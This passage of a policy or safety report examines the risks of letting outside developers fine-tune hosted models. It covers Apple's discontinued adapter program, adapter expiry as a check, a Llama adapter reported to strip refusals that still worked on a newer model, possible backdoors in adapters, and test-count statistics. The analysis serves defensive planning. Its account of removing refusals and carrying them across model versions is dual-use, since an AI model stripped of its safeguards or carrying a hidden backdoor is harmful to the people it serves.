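Apple's real model was not unusually capable, so giving out files for it was less risky than it would be for a stronger model. In Apple's 2025 human evaluation, its model did better than Qwen-2.5-3B and was competitive with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B in English. Anyone could download those three models and train away their refusals. By the reasoning that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, Apple's files probably added little to what an attacker could already do. However, the graders judged general quality, not dangerous skills.

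For the same reason, Apple's experience is a poor precedent for the owner of a leading closed model. Apple risked little by letting developers train without permission, because its model was small and had close substitutes. Offsite tuning is meant for companies with much stronger models, which would have more to lose from a release.

### The end of the program

In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum whether there would be a toolkit for OS 27, the next generation of its operating systems. The reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that Apple was no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27. It gave no reason, so the decision isn't evidence that adapters caused harm or that they were safe.

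Developers can still customize a model for Apple's devices, but they have to bring their own. Apple promotes a new framework called Core AI for this. During Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session with its engineers, the panel advised developers to try better prompts first and to fine-tune an open model if those weren't enough. A developer who fine-tunes an open model could still damage its refusals, but this would not affect Apple's own model.

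While the program lasted, developers had to retrain their adapters for each new version of the model. An older clause from Apple's agreement, reprinted in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, required them to keep adapters compatible with the current version. This could have meant frequent retraining, since an Apple engineer said the model had been updated twice in the past year. The current agreement has dropped the requirement.

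An offsite provider could use a similar rule as a safety measure. If every adapter expired when the model changed, users would have to submit new ones, which the provider could examine with its latest tests. An adapter with an undiscovered backdoor would then work only until the next model change. The burden would fall mainly on honest users, who would have to retrain their adapters. A malicious user could retrain too, but would have to get past the provider's checks each time.

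### An adapter that worked on a newer model

The provider would have to enforce such an expiry date, because an old adapter may still work on a new version of the model. According to the model card for *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, its maker derived an adapter from a copy of Llama 3 70B without refusals and merged it into the newer Llama 3.1 70B. The maker called the result "fully uncensored in my tests" and said its quality remained high, but that measuring the effect on benchmarks would take a more rigorous evaluation.

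This informal report doesn't give refusal rates or the number of test prompts, so it can't show how much of the effect carried over. But it suggests that such a transfer is feasible in a model much larger than the two Gemma models in the controlled test of refusal vectors. It also suggests that a provider can't rely on a routine model update to disable a harmful adapter it has already accepted.

The case is less informative about emulators because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are both complete models with the same number of layers, and the adapter could change layers throughout the model.

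People tend to publish a merged model when it works, and few would write a page about one that kept refusing or produced nonsense. A collection of these pages would therefore overstate how often transfer succeeds. The same selection bias affects any experiment that draws its harmful adapters from public sites, including the test of weight translation on 14 downloaded adapters.

### The missing count of harmful adapters

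To plan its checks, a provider needs to know how many of the adapters it receives are likely to be harmful. Apple could have learned something about this from its adapter program. It knows how many developers asked for permission to deploy adapters and how many it turned down, and it may know whether any adapter broke its rules. It doesn't seem to have published any of this information.

The lack of publicly known incidents is weak evidence that harmful adapters were rare. The adapted models ran on people's own devices, so a harmful answer would have become known only if someone reported it. Even then, the person might have blamed the app or the original model, since few users would know an adapter was involved.

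A record of careful tests would be more useful, but it would have to be a long one. If a provider tested n adapters chosen at random and found no harmful ones, it could be about 95% confident that the true share was below

3 / n

After 300 clean results, up to 1% of adapters could still be harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean results. Both limits apply only to harm that the tests can detect.

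Even good figures from Apple might not apply to an offsite tuning service. Apple's developers had to identify themselves and wanted to publish an app, which probably put off some people with bad intentions. Those people could also get a similar model elsewhere anonymously. A provider with a much more capable model would offer attackers something they couldn't download, so it might receive a larger share of harmful adapters than Apple did.
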